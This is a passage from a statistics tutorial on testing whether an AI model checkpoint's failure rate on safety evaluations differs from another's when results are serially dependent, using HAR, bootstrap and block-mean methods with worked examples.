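Here $\hat\Omega_A$ and $\hat\Omega_B$ are the averages of $K_A$ and $K_B$ squared wave coefficients from runs A and B, respectively. Wave $k$ is $\sqrt2\cos(2\pi kt/n)$ when $k$ is odd and $\sqrt2\sin(2\pi kt/n)$ when $k$ is even, so it completes $k$ full cycles over the run. The runs may differ in length and number of waves but must be independent of each other.

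### Equal long-run variances

If both runs have the same long-run variance $\Omega$, the analyst can pool the two estimates, weighting each by its number of waves:

$$\hat\Omega_{\text{pool}}=\frac{K_A\hat\Omega_A+K_B\hat\Omega_B}{K_A+K_B}$$

In large samples $K_A\hat\Omega_A/\Omega$ follows a chi-square distribution with $K_A$ degrees of freedom, and likewise for run B. The sum of two independent chi-square variables is again chi-square, and its degrees of freedom add up. The pooled statistic,

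$$t_{\text{pool}}=\frac{\bar y_B-\bar y_A}{\sqrt{\hat\Omega_{\text{pool}}\,(1/n_A+1/n_B)}}$$

therefore has a t-distribution with $K_A+K_B$ degrees of freedom. This is Student's test with $K$ in place of $n-1$.

Equal long-run variance is a strong assumption for two checkpoints, even if their failure rates are the same. Pooling does the most harm when the shorter run has the larger long-run variance. Suppose run A has 1,000 items, run B has 200, B's long-run variance is three times A's, and each estimate uses ten waves. The pooled formula then underestimates the variance of the difference by a quarter, and the false-alarm rate is about 9% instead of 5%.

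### Matching two moments

Without pooling, the squared denominator of the statistic is

$$\hat V=\frac{\hat\Omega_A}{n_A}+\frac{\hat\Omega_B}{n_B}$$

Write $V$ for its true value and $w$ for the share of $V$ that comes from run A, which is $(\Omega_A/n_A)/V$. For a fixed number of waves and long runs,

$$\frac{\hat V}{V}\approx w\,\frac{\chi^2_{K_A}}{K_A}+(1-w)\,\frac{\chi^2_{K_B}}{K_B}$$

The distribution of this weighted sum changes with $w$, which the analyst doesn't know, so no single table of thresholds is exactly right.

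Hounyo and Kim apply Satterthwaite's approximation again, with $\chi^2_\kappa/\kappa$ as the single scaled chi-square variable. A chi-square variable with $K$ degrees of freedom has mean $K$ and variance $2K$. Both sides therefore have a mean of 1 whatever the value of $\kappa$, and only the variances need matching:

$$\frac{2}{\kappa}=\frac{2w^2}{K_A}+\frac{2(1-w)^2}{K_B}$$

Solving for $\kappa$ and writing out $w$ gives the adjusted degrees of freedom:

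$$K_{\text{adf}}=\frac{\left(\Omega_A/n_A+\Omega_B/n_B\right)^2}{\dfrac{(\Omega_A/n_A)^2}{K_A}+\dfrac{(\Omega_B/n_B)^2}{K_B}}$$

This is the Welch–Satterthwaite equation with long-run variances in place of sample variances and $K$ in place of $n-1$. Hounyo and Kim write it in an algebraically equivalent form using the ratio $\rho=n_B/n_A$.

$K_{\text{adf}}$ is at least the smaller of $K_A$ and $K_B$ and at most $K_A+K_B$. If run A has a much larger long-run variance than run B, or far fewer items, nearly all the uncertainty comes from A and $K_{\text{adf}}$ approaches $K_A$. If the runs have equal long-run variances and equal lengths, $K_{\text{adf}}$ is $4K_AK_B/(K_A+K_B)$. This equals $K_A+K_B$ only if the two runs also use the same number of waves. The pooled and unpooled statistics are then equal too.

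The approximation is exact when all the variance comes from one run. It is also exact when $w=K_A/(K_A+K_B)$, because the two chi-square variables then have equal weights and their weighted sum is a scaled chi-square variable. At other values of $w$, the mean and variance are correct but the shape of the distribution is slightly wrong.

The analyst puts the estimates $\hat\Omega_A$ and $\hat\Omega_B$ into the formula, which adds a little more error. Two equal runs with eight waves each should have 16 degrees of freedom. Because the formula can never give more than 16, noise in the estimates can only lower it, to about 14.6 on average. This raises the 5% threshold only from 2.12 to 2.14. Hounyo and Kim mention that one could estimate the long-run variances in this formula with more waves than the statistic uses, but they don't do so.

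As with kernel estimates, the normal threshold of 1.96 is valid only in the limit. In the limit used here, the number of waves for each run grows with the run's length, but more slowly.

### A worked example

In a new example, checkpoints C and D have runs of different lengths. C fails 48 of 400 items (12%), and D fails 54 of 300 (18%). The series estimates of the long-run variance are 0.32 for C, from 12 waves, and 0.59 for D, from 8 waves.

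The ordinary variances are about 0.106 and 0.148, so the design factors are 3 and 4. Autoregressions with lag-1 correlations of roughly 0.5 and 0.6 would produce these factors. The 400 items of C carry about as much information as 130 independent items, and the 300 items of D about as much as 75.

| | Ordinary Welch test | Welch-type HAR test |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of C's failure rate | 0.000265 | 0.000800 |
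| Variance of D's failure rate | 0.000494 | 0.001967 |
| Standard error of the difference | 2.75 points | 5.26 points |
| t-statistic | 2.18 | 1.14 |
| Degrees of freedom | 580 | 14.3 |
| 5% threshold | 1.96 | 2.14 |
| p-value | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| 95% interval for the rise | 0.6 to 11.4 points | −5.3 to 17.3 points |

The degrees of freedom in the last column come from

$$K_{\text{adf}}=\frac{(0.000800+0.001967)^2}{0.000800^2/12+0.001967^2/8}\approx14.3$$

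Run D contributes 71% of the variance, so its 8 waves count for more than C's 12.

Most of the change in the p-value comes from the larger standard error. A statistic of 1.14 gives a p-value of 0.25 under the normal distribution and 0.27 under the t-distribution with 14 degrees of freedom. The degrees of freedom matter more near the significance threshold. At this standard error, a gap must reach 10.3 points to be significant under the normal distribution and 11.3 under the t-distribution.

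The p-value of 0.27 is not evidence that D is as safe as C, because the interval includes a rise of 17 points, which would more than double the failure rate. If the failure rates and the dependence stayed the same, both runs would need to be a little over three times as long for a six-point gap to be significant.

Pooling would make little difference here. The pooled long-run variance is 0.428, which gives a statistic of 1.20 on 20 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.24.

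Hounyo and Kim's applications show larger reversals. Average US inflation differed by 1.4 percentage points between the periods before and after September 2008. Welch's test gave a p-value below 0.001 for this difference, and the HAR version gave 0.36. For unemployment, the p-value rose from 0.035 to 0.75. In the working-from-home experiment, the p-value for calls answered per minute changed the most, rising from below 0.001 to 0.14. These series are probably far more persistent than the scores of most evaluations.

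### Several scores at once

An evaluation may report separate failure rates for several kinds of harm, and a developer may want to ask whether any of them has changed. For $p$ scores, Hounyo and Kim replace the squared t-statistic with a Wald statistic,

$$W=(\bar y_B-\bar y_A)'\left(\frac{\hat\Omega_A}{n_A}+\frac{\hat\Omega_B}{n_B}\right)^{-1}(\bar y_B-\bar y_A)$$

in which the averages are vectors and the long-run variances are $p\times p$ matrices. The degrees of freedom come from the same moment matching, applied to the sum of the diagonal elements of the matrix in brackets. The analyst multiplies $W$ by $(K_{\text{adf}}-p+1)/(pK_{\text{adf}})$ and compares the result with an F-distribution on $p$ and $K_{\text{adf}}-p+1$ degrees of freedom. With one score this is the t-test above.

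Each additional score uses up a degree of freedom, which matters most when there are few waves. In the working-from-home data, Hounyo and Kim tested four outcomes jointly with three waves per group. The Wald statistic was 18.6, which has a p-value of 0.001 under the usual chi-square distribution. But $K_{\text{adf}}$ can be at most 6 here, so the F-test has at most 3 denominator degrees of freedom, and its p-value was 0.32. A developer with ten harm categories and short runs would do better to test a single overall score, or a few categories chosen in advance.

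### Choosing the number of waves from the data

Hounyo and Kim set $K$ separately for each run, with a rule that Sun proposed in *A heteroskedasticity and autocorrelation robust F test* (2013). The derivation appears in a 2012 manuscript of that paper, *Heteroscedasticity and Autocorrelation Robust F Test Using Orthonormal Series Variance Estimator*. It weighs the bias from too many waves against the noise from too few, for a test that uses the normal threshold. The bias is a fraction of about $\beta K^2/n^2$ of the long-run variance, where $\beta$ depends on the autocorrelations, and the effect of the noise is proportional to $1/K$. For a single average tested at the 5% level, the error in the false-alarm rate is at most about

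$$0.115\,|\beta|\,\frac{K^2}{n^2}+\frac{0.277}{K}$$

Minimising this expression makes $K$ proportional to $|\beta|^{-1/3}n^{2/3}$. In the manuscript, the rule at the 5% level is

$$K=\left\lceil0.42293\,|\beta|^{-1/3}\,n^{2/3}\right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The analyst estimates $\beta$ by fitting a first-order autoregression to the deviations from the run's average. If the fitted lag-1 correlation is $\hat r$, the bias formula reduces to

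$$|\beta|=\frac{\pi^2}{3}\cdot\frac{|\hat r|}{(1-\hat r)^2}$$

With $\hat r=0.5$ and 400 items, $|\beta|$ is 6.58 and $K$ is 13.

Hounyo and Kim's appendix leads to a different number. Two variances of an autoregression matter here, the variance of the new noise at each step, $\sigma^2$, and the long-run variance, $\sigma^2/(1-r)^2$. In Sun's manuscript, $\hat\Sigma$ is the noise variance and $\hat\Omega$ is the long-run variance, and the relative bias is the bias, computed from $\hat\Sigma$, divided by $\hat\Omega$. Hounyo and Kim's appendix defines $\hat\Sigma$ as the long-run variance but uses it both to compute the bias and as the divisor. Following the appendix literally gives $(1-\hat r)^4$ instead of $(1-\hat r)^2$ in the denominator of $|\beta|$. At $\hat r=0.5$ and 400 items, $|\beta|$ is then 26.3 and $K$ is 8.

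The published simulations seem to have used the smaller numbers of waves. At a lag-1 correlation of 0.8 and 400 observations, Sun's formula gives six waves per series and the literal reading gives two. A test with the normal threshold would raise false alarms about 8% of the time with six waves and about 12% with two. Hounyo and Kim report 12.6%, which is closer to the rate with two waves.

The constant 0.42293 also looks like a mistake. Minimising the expression above gives $(4.8415/4)^{1/3}=1.0657$. The value 0.42293 is $4.8415^{1/3}/4$, which puts the 4 outside the cube root. Hounyo and Kim use the same constant and cite the 2013 paper for it. With 1.0657, the rule would give 31 waves instead of 13.

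A further correction works in the opposite direction. Sun's bias formula assumes that the waves come in pairs, a cosine and a sine at each frequency, so the fastest of $K$ waves completes only $K/2$ cycles. Hounyo and Kim's fastest wave completes $K$ cycles, which makes the bias four times as large for the same $K$. Sun's 2011 working paper gives this larger value for sine waves that also complete up to $K$ cycles.

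That working paper also has a different rule for $K$. The analyst states the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, for example 5.5% for a nominal 5% test. When dependence is positive, the rule uses as many waves as this limit allows, because additional waves increase power. For one average at these levels it is

$$K=n\sqrt{\frac{0.0437}{|\beta|}}$$

rounded to the nearest whole number, with the larger value of $|\beta|$. The table compares the rules for a run of 400 items.

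| Rule | $r=0.2$ | $r=0.5$ | $r=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hounyo and Kim's appendix, read literally | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| Sun's formula, printed constant | 23 | 13 | 6 |
| Sun's formula, constant 1.0657 | 58 | 31 | 15 |
| Same, with the bias of Hounyo and Kim's waves | 37 | 20 | 10 |
| False-alarm limit of 5.5%, Hounyo and Kim's waves | 41 | 16 | 5 |

The choice between the first two rows hardly changes the p-value in the example of checkpoints C and D. Sun's formula with the printed constant would give 13 and 9 waves, and the literal reading would give 8 and 5. With the same long-run variances, the first choice would give 16 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.27, and the second would give 9 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.28.

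The choice matters more under strong dependence. At $r=0.8$, two equal runs with two waves each have at most 4 degrees of freedom and a threshold of 2.78, compared with 12 degrees of freedom and 2.18 for six waves each. The literal reading therefore protects against false alarms but loses much power. The rule with a stated limit seems the easiest to defend, because a developer can fix the acceptable false-alarm rate before seeing the scores. The Stata commands har and hart, which Sun helped write, run HAR tests for time-series regressions and choose the smoothing based on both false alarms and power.

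### Why K needs a cap

All these rules divide by a power of $|\beta|$, which goes to zero with the estimated lag-1 correlation $\hat r$. For a run of 400 items, Sun's formula with the printed constant gives $K=41$ waves at $\hat r=0.05$, 72 at 0.01 and 155 at 0.001. When the items are independent, $\hat r$ has a standard error of about 0.05, so these differences in $K$ come from chance alone.

The rule occasionally gives more waves than a run can support. In a run of 400 items, a wave with 250 cycles takes the same values as one with 150 cycles, apart from the sign. Its squared coefficient duplicates one already in the average, so it adds no degree of freedom. With Hounyo and Kim's waves, $K$ must therefore stay below half the number of items.

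That limit is far too high if the autoregression is the wrong model. For 400 items in the clusters of 20 described earlier, whose design factor is 2.9, Sun's formula with the printed constant gives 32 waves. The fastest completes a cycle every 12.5 items, which is shorter than a cluster, so it misses the variation between clusters. On average, the 32 waves give a design factor of about 1.5, while ten would give 2.4 and five would give 2.7.

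A sensible cap therefore keeps the fastest wave's cycle several times longer than the longest cluster or burst that the evaluator considers plausible. For clusters of 20 in a run of 400, this means about five waves. Fewer waves mean a higher threshold. Two equal runs with five waves each have 10 degrees of freedom and a threshold of 2.23, so the test needs a difference about 14% larger than if the long-run variances were known. Hounyo and Kim impose a minimum on $K$ for joint tests but no maximum.

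### A bootstrap threshold

Hounyo and Kim also propose simulating the threshold instead of taking it from a t-table. A bootstrap creates many artificial data sets from the observed one and recomputes the statistic on each. The wild bootstrap does this by multiplying each deviation from the average by a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. Independent multipliers would destroy the serial dependence, so Hounyo and Kim use multipliers that change slowly along the run. The procedure for one score per item is as follows.

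1. Subtract each run's average from its scores to get the deviations $\hat u_t$.
2. Choose $K$ for each run, estimate the long-run variances and compute the t-statistic.
3. For each run, draw $2K$ independent random numbers $a_1,\dots,a_K$ and $b_1,\dots,b_K$ with mean 0 and variance 1, and form a multiplier for every item:
$$\eta_t=\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[a_k\cos\frac{2\pi kt}{n}+b_k\sin\frac{2\pi kt}{n}\right]$$
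4. Build an artificial run by adding $\hat u_t\eta_t$ to the average of all items in both runs. Because both artificial runs get the same average, equality holds in the artificial data by design.
5. Compute the t-statistic of the artificial runs, with the same waves and the same $K$ as in step 2.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times. Hounyo and Kim used 399 repetitions.
7. Report a difference at the 5% level if the absolute value of the original statistic exceeds the 95th percentile of the absolute artificial ones.

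For checkpoints C and D, the common average in step 4 is 102 failures in 700 items, or 14.6%. The p-value is the share of artificial statistics whose absolute value is at least 1.14.

The multipliers have a variance of exactly 1 at every item, because $\cos^2+\sin^2=1$ at each frequency. The correlation between the multipliers of two items $h$ steps apart is

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\cos\frac{2\pi kh}{n}$$

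For run C, with 400 items and 12 waves, the correlation between multipliers is 0.99 for neighbouring items, 0.45 for items ten steps apart and close to zero at fifteen steps. Neighbouring deviations are multiplied by almost the same number, so a burst of failures remains a burst in the artificial run. The long-run variance of the artificial data equals a series estimate from the original run with $2K$ waves, a cosine and a sine at each of the first $K$ frequencies. The bootstrap is therefore subject to the same bias from waves that are too fast, and it needs the same cap on $K$.

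This version avoids the approximation in the Welch-type degrees of freedom, but its theoretical support is limited. Hounyo and Kim prove that the bootstrap distribution approaches the true one when $K$ grows with the length of the run, but more slowly. The plain normal threshold is also valid under those conditions, so the proof doesn't establish that the bootstrap is more accurate, and evidence for that has to come from simulations.

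When the original scores are pass-or-fail, the artificial scores are no longer 0 or 1. If the random numbers in step 3 come from a symmetric distribution such as the normal, the artificial statistics are symmetric around zero. The bootstrap then will not reproduce the skew that the statistic's actual distribution can have when failures are rare.

### Comparing block means

A simpler alternative needs neither waves nor a long-run variance formula. The analyst cuts each run into a few consecutive blocks, takes the average score of each block, and applies a t-test to those averages. Ibragimov and Müller, in *t−statistic based correlation and heterogeneity robust inference*, developed the method for one sample, and they published a two-sample version in 2016. With $q_A$ and $q_B$ blocks of equal length within each run, the statistic is

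$$t_{\text{block}}=\frac{\bar y_B-\bar y_A}{\sqrt{s_A^2/q_A+s_B^2/q_B}}$$

where $s_A^2$ and $s_B^2$ are now the sample variances of the block averages. The threshold comes from a t-distribution with $\min(q_A,q_B)-1$ degrees of freedom.

The method works because most of the dependence in a run is between results in the same block. If blocks are much longer than the range of the dependence, only results near a boundary are related to results in the next block, so the block averages are nearly independent. Each block average is also approximately normal because it averages many results.

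The block averages need not have equal variances. Ibragimov and Müller rely on a theorem of Bakirov and Székely about the ordinary one-sample t-test on independent normal values with a common mean. At any level up to 8.3%, unequal variances can only lower the test's false-alarm rate. As an extreme example, suppose the true mean is zero and only one of the $q$ values varies, while the others are exactly zero. If that value is $x$, the average is $x/q$ and the standard error is $|x|/q$, so the t-statistic is always 1 or −1 and never reaches the threshold.

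This property would help evaluators if the variance changed during a run, for example because the harder items came last. The waves don't give the same protection, since Hounyo and Kim's theory assumes a constant long-run variance within each run.

The guarantee is narrower for two samples. According to Hounyo and Kim, it depends on a 1998 result by Bakirov that requires more than seven blocks in each run and a sufficiently small significance level. The block test also uses a conservative number of degrees of freedom, $\min(q_A,q_B)-1$, which is the lowest value the Welch formula can give with $q-1$ in place of $K$.

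With ten blocks per run, checkpoints C and D have blocks of 40 and 30 items. If the spread of the block averages gave the same long-run variances as before, the statistic would again be 1.14. The test would have 9 degrees of freedom, a threshold of 2.26 and a p-value of 0.28. The Welch formula would instead give 15 degrees of freedom and a threshold of 2.13.

The number of blocks plays the same role as $K$. More blocks give more power, but the blocks are then shorter, so their averages are less independent and vary too little. With ten blocks of 40 items from an autoregression, the estimated long-run variance is too low by about 4% at $r=0.5$ and 12% at $r=0.8$. Ibragimov and Müller calculate that with independent data, a one-sample test on 16 blocks has at most 5.8 percentage points less power than a test with known variance. The loss is larger with fewer blocks, so the choice is hardest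 when the dependence reaches so far that only a handful of blocks would be independent.

Hounyo and Kim criticise the method because it has no rule for choosing the number of blocks, and the choice can change the result. For calls per minute in the working-from-home data, the test with eight blocks gave a p-value of 0.03, while both of their own tests gave 0.14. They attribute the difference to blocks that were too short for such a persistent series. Their own tests only partly avoid the problem, because they choose the number of waves using an autoregression that may not fit the data.

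Blocks have a clear advantage when the evaluator knows where the dependence ends. In the run of 400 items with clusters of 20, each of the ten blocks of 40 holds two whole clusters. The block averages are then independent, and their spread reflects the full design factor.

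## False-alarm rates, power and rare failures

The best evidence on how these tests perform comes from the simulations in which Hounyo and Kim also measured the false alarms of Welch's test. They simulated pairs of autoregressive series with 30 to 400 results each and lag-1 correlations from 0 to 0.95, and ran every test at the 5% level. The table shows the false-alarm rates, in percent, for seven of the 20 settings. "Normal threshold" means that the statistic with long-run variances was compared with 1.96.

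| Results per series | Lag-1 correlation | Welch | Normal threshold | Welch-type HAR | Bootstrap | 6 blocks | 8 blocks | 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.8 | 53.7 | 27.3 | 10.5 | 10.3 | 14.9 | 21.1 | 26.5 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 77.9 | 60.7 | 39.7 | 40.0 | 47.9 | 54.9 | 60.6 |
| 200 | 0 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 25.6 | 8.3 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
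| 200 | 0.8 | 52.4 | 13.2 | 4.3 | 6.9 | 4.1 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 76.9 | 23.2 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 12.1 | 17.3 | 22.6 |
| 400 | 0.95 | 75.9 | 14.8 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 12.0 |

A rate near 5% has a simulation error of about 0.6 points, so a gap of one point between two tests means little.

With 200 results and a correlation of 0.8, using the long-run variance cuts the false-alarm rate from 52.4% to 13.2%, and adjusting the degrees of freedom cuts it further to 4.3%. The adjustment has a large effect because the rule for $K$ gives only about two waves per series here, and therefore at most four degrees of freedom.

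With 30 results per series and a correlation of 0.95, every method gives false alarms about 40% of the time or more. The design factor is 39, so each series carries less information than a single independent result. With 400 results, which are worth about ten independent ones, the HAR test's false-alarm rate is close to 5% again.

The block test's false-alarm rate depends heavily on the number of blocks. On independent data, the test is too cautious with all three block counts because its degrees of freedom are conservative. With 200 results and a correlation of 0.95 between consecutive results, going from six blocks to ten raises the false-alarm rate from 12% to 23%, because each of the ten blocks holds only 20 results, and results 20 steps apart still have a correlation of 0.36.

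These simulations favour the HAR test in two ways. The data follow the autoregressive model that the rule for $K$ assumes, and the two series have the same length, variance and correlation, so the Welch-style adjustment has almost nothing to correct. Hounyo and Kim tried unequal variances only in joint tests of two or more outcomes. In the three-outcome design with unequal variances, one outcome had four times the variance in the second sample. With 200 results and a correlation of 0.8, the false-alarm rate was 4.7% for the HAR test, 4.0% for the bootstrap and 47.8% for the chi-square threshold, which is the joint counterpart of 1.96.

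### Power at equal false-alarm rates

Hounyo and Kim also compared power, after setting each test's threshold so that its false-alarm rate was exactly 5%. In one setting, with 200 results per series and a correlation of 0.8, the true difference was 0.57 standard deviations of a single result. The block tests detected it 41 to 44% of the time, the HAR test 34% and the bootstrap 27%. A test that used the true long-run variance would detect it about 48% of the time.

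The HAR test's disadvantage comes mostly from its small number of waves. Against this difference, a t-test with 4 degrees of freedom has a power of about 31%. With 18 degrees of freedom, which ten independent blocks per series would give, the power is about 44%. Sun's formula with the printed constant would give four waves per series instead of two, and raise the power to about 39%.

Hounyo and Kim call the block test's advantage notional, because an analyst cannot equalise the false-alarm rates without knowing the true dependence. But the unadjusted block tests already had false-alarm rates of 4.1 to 5.7% here, so an analyst would have kept most of the advantage. A stronger objection is that the same blocks give far too many false alarms at a correlation of 0.95. The choice of test matters less at a correlation of 0.5, where power was 84 to 87% for the block tests, 83% for the HAR test and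 77% for the bootstrap.

Joint tests lose power quickly as the number of outcomes grows. With 200 results and a correlation of 0.6, the HAR test's power fell from 45% for two outcomes to 11% for eight, and the bootstrap's fell from 48% to 19%.

### The working-from-home experiment

Hounyo and Kim then reanalysed an experiment that Bloom and colleagues published in 2015. The travel company CTrip had randomly assigned some of its staff to work from home, and the data track the average performance of the home and office groups over time. The p-values are:

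| Outcome | Welch | Welch-type HAR | Bootstrap | 8 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly calls (log) | 0.021 | 0.091 | 0.065 | 0.228 |
| Calls per minute (log) | <0.001 | 0.139 | 0.145 | 0.032 |
| Phone time (log) | 0.426 | 0.495 | 0.492 | 0.711 |
| Overall score | 0.184 | 0.425 | 0.492 | 0.554 |
| All four jointly | – | 0.322 | 0.290 | 0.234 |

Two differences are significant under Welch's test, about 6% in weekly calls and 3% in calls per minute. Neither is significant under the HAR test or the bootstrap. For the joint bootstrap test, the text of the paper gives a p-value of 0.44 instead of the 0.290 in its table. The 0.44 probably comes from the wrong column of the table, the one for six blocks, where the value is 0.444. The joint test is not significant with either p-value.

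This is weak evidence that working from home made no difference. With only three waves per group, the joint test could have detected only a very large effect. Both groups also worked for the same company over the same period. Any ups and downs they shared would cancel when one average is subtracted from the other, but the test assumes the series are independent and so overstates the uncertainty.

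### The smallest detectable change

Before running an evaluation, a developer can calculate how large a change it is likely to detect. For two runs of $n$ results with failure rate $p$ and design factor $D$, the smallest difference that a 5% test detects 80% of the time is approximately

$$\delta=(1.96+0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2\,p(1-p)\,D}{n}}$$

Here 0.84 is the 80th percentile of the standard normal distribution. With a failure rate of 10%, a design factor of 3 and 1,000 results per checkpoint, $\delta$ is 6.5 percentage points. If the results were independent, $\delta$ would be 3.8 points. Detecting a 3.8-point difference with dependent results would require 3,000 results per checkpoint.

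A design factor of 3 is realistic. Kaplan found that the correlation between answers to paraphrases of the same question multiplied the variance of a comparison by a factor of 0.9 to 3.0.

The formula uses the variance at a 10% failure rate for both checkpoints. A checkpoint that fails more often also has a larger variance, so rises are harder to detect than falls. Allowing for this, the smallest detectable rise in the example is 7.4 points and the smallest detectable fall is 5.6. The table gives the smallest detectable rise from 10%, in percentage points:

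| Results per checkpoint | $D=1$ | $D=3$ | $D=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 6.7 | 12.5 | 23.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.1 | 7.4 | 13.9 |
| 3,000 | 2.3 | 4.1 | 7.4 |

These figures assume that the long-run variance is known. With only five waves per run, using the t-threshold raises the 6.5 points to about 7.2. A developer who worries more about missing a deterioration can choose higher power. Kaplan's multipliers for the smallest detectable difference are 1.16 for 90% power and 1.29 for 95%.

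Small safety evaluations can miss large changes. Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only shifts of 11 to 23 points or more in the refusal rate. When a comparison detects no change, Kaplan therefore reports how large a change it could have missed, using the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. For checkpoints C and D in the previous section, that range is about 15 points either way.

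### When failures are rare

Many safety evaluations have failure rates far below 10%, and Hounyo and Kim's simulations do not cover them. Their closest test replaced the normal noise with strongly skewed noise, which they say gave very similar results. But an average of 200 observations with that noise has a skewness of only about 0.2, compared with about 1.2 for an average of 200 pass-or-fail scores with a failure rate of 2% and a lag-1 correlation of 0.5.

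Telecommunications engineers have the same problem with transmission errors, which are rare and come in bursts. Crow and Miles (1977), in *Confidence Limits for Digital Error Rates from Dependent Transmissions*, used a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance of an error depends only on whether the previous transmission failed. With failure rate $p$ and lag-1 correlation $r$, the two chances are

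$$P(\text{fail after a failure})=p+r(1-p),\qquad P(\text{fail after a pass})=p(1-r)$$

At $p=0.02$ and $r=0.5$, an item fails 51% of the time after a failure and 1% of the time after a pass. Bursts of consecutive failures average about two items, so a run of 1,000 items has about 20 failures in about ten bursts.

Ten bursts are too few for a good normal approximation. The number of failures has a standard deviation of 7.7, compared with 4.4 under independence, and is about as skewed as a Poisson count with a mean between three and four. The usual 95% interval for a run with 20 failures is 0.5% to 3.5%. Crow and Miles look for the lowest and highest failure rates at which 20 failures would still be plausible, using the variance that each rate implies. Their normal-approximation formula gives 0.9% to 4.2%. The interval extends further upwards because counts vary more at higher failure rates.

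According to *Approximate confidence intervals for the parameters of a stationary binary markov chain*, likelihood-ratio intervals for this model have error rates closer to the intended level than the intervals Crow proposed in 1979, which are built on the sample proportion. A likelihood-ratio interval contains the failure rates under which the observed sequence is not much less probable than under the best-fitting rate.

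With only 20 failures, the analyst cannot estimate the dependence precisely, whichever interval they use. The estimated chance of failing after a failure has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, and a 95% interval around 51% corresponds to design factors from 1.8 to 6.2. A wave estimate of the long-run variance is also imprecise because the data contain so few bursts.

If two checkpoints are equally safe and their runs have the same length, the difference between their averages is symmetric around zero, so the skew cancels. Power remains low, however. With 1,000 items per checkpoint, a rise from 2% to 4% would be significant only about a third of the time, compared with three-quarters if the items were independent. Even lower rates require impractically large samples. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing 0.4% from 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies per model, and a design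 factor of 3 would raise that to about 12,000.

### When a run has no failures

If every item passes, all deviations from the average are zero and so is the estimated long-run variance. The wave, block and bootstrap methods all give a standard error of zero, as if the failure rate were known exactly. The lag-1 correlation is zero divided by zero, so the rule for $K$ gives no value.

A model can have a failure rate above zero and still show no failures in a run. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives a 0.7% chance of no failures in 1,000 independent trials when the true failure rate is 0.5%. If the trials have a lag-1 correlation of 0.5, failures at the same rate fall into fewer bursts, and the chance rises to about 8%.

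When $n$ items produce no failures, the developer can still report an upper limit for the failure rate $p$. If the items are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives a limit of about $3/n$, known as the rule of three, or 0.3% for 1,000 items. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes how medical researchers use this rule and exact binomial limits for complications that have not yet occurred. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023) notes that exact limits are conservative but guarantee their coverage. This guarantee depends on independence.

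Under the Markov chain, the chance of no failures is $(1-p)\,[1-p(1-r)]^{n-1}$, and the limit becomes approximately

$$p_{\max}\approx\frac{3}{n(1-r)}$$

For rare failures, $1/(1-r)$ is the average length of a burst, so the limit is three times that length divided by the number of items. For 1,000 items, this gives 0.6% if bursts last two items on average and 1.5% if they last five.

The effective sample size can instead be used in an exact binomial interval. The CDC, the US public health agency, uses such an interval for survey percentages and reports that it performs well near zero and is generally conservative. With a design factor of 3, the 1,000 items count as 333 and the limit is 0.9%, which is higher than necessary under the Markov chain. For estimates with no events, slides from the FCSM, a US federal committee on statistical methods, prescribe the actual sample size instead. That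 would give a one-sided limit of 0.3%, which is too low if failures come in bursts.

A developer cannot estimate burst length from a run with no failures. Crow and Miles therefore call the upper limit indeterminate in this case, though they expect it to be at least as high as the limit for independent trials. The developer can take the burst length from earlier checkpoints or report the limit for several plausible lengths.

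To compare a checkpoint that had no failures with one that had some, the developer can count bursts instead of failures. If the bursts are independent and the runs equally long, each burst is equally likely to fall in either run when nothing has changed. Six bursts against none gives a p-value of $2\times0.5^6=0.03$, while five against none gives 0.06. Six failures in three bursts would not be enough to show a change at the 5% level. The test can detect a change in how often bursts occur, but not in how long they last.

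### Comparing a checkpoint with itself

All these methods rely on a model of the dependence, but a developer can check the false-alarm rate directly by comparing two runs of the same checkpoint. Any significant difference is a false alarm, so the fraction of significant differences across many such pairs estimates the rate under the developer's own conditions.

Kaplan did this with 40 model configurations, each of which answered every question twice. The 95% intervals for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases for questions about self-interest, one for questions about accepting oversight, and none for harmful requests. A correct method would produce about two false alarms in 40, but two is also compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 15%. A check of this size would detect the 26% rate that Welch's test has at a correlation of 0.5, but it could easily miss a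 rate of 10%.

The repeated runs should differ in the same ways as real checkpoint runs do. Kaplan's paired samples agreed well, but the same unmodified model scored 2.8 points lower on self-interest when it ran on a later server instance (95% interval 0.3 to 5.6 points). After Kaplan set aside replies that took no position, the gap shrank to 0.3 points and was no longer significant. Two runs on one server would not reveal such an effect. If the two checkpoints will receive separate samples of items, the repeated runs need separate samples too.

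Counting false alarms takes many runs, because each pair of runs yields only a yes or a no. A developer with few runs can instead compare the variance of the run averages with the test's squared standard error. The ratio should be close to 1. With ten runs of one checkpoint, it would exceed 1.9 by chance 5% of the time. If the squared standard error left out a design factor of 3, the ratio would exceed 1.9 more than three-quarters of the time.

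## Checkpoints scored on the same items

Developers usually put the same items to every checkpoint. A prompt that gets past the safeguards of checkpoint A will then often get past those of checkpoint B too. The scores of the two runs are therefore correlated, and the two-sample test's condition of independent runs fails. The variance of the difference has a third term, which that test leaves out:

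$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y_B-\bar y_A)=\mathrm{Var}(\bar y_A)+\mathrm{Var}(\bar y_B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\bar y_A,\bar y_B)$$

The covariance of the two averages is the sum of the covariances of all $n^2$ pairs with one result from each run, divided by $n^2$. If both runs use the same order, it approaches $\Omega_{AB}/n$ in large samples, where

$$\Omega_{AB}=\sum_{h=-\infty}^{\infty}\mathrm{Cov}(y_{A,t},\,y_{B,t+h})$$

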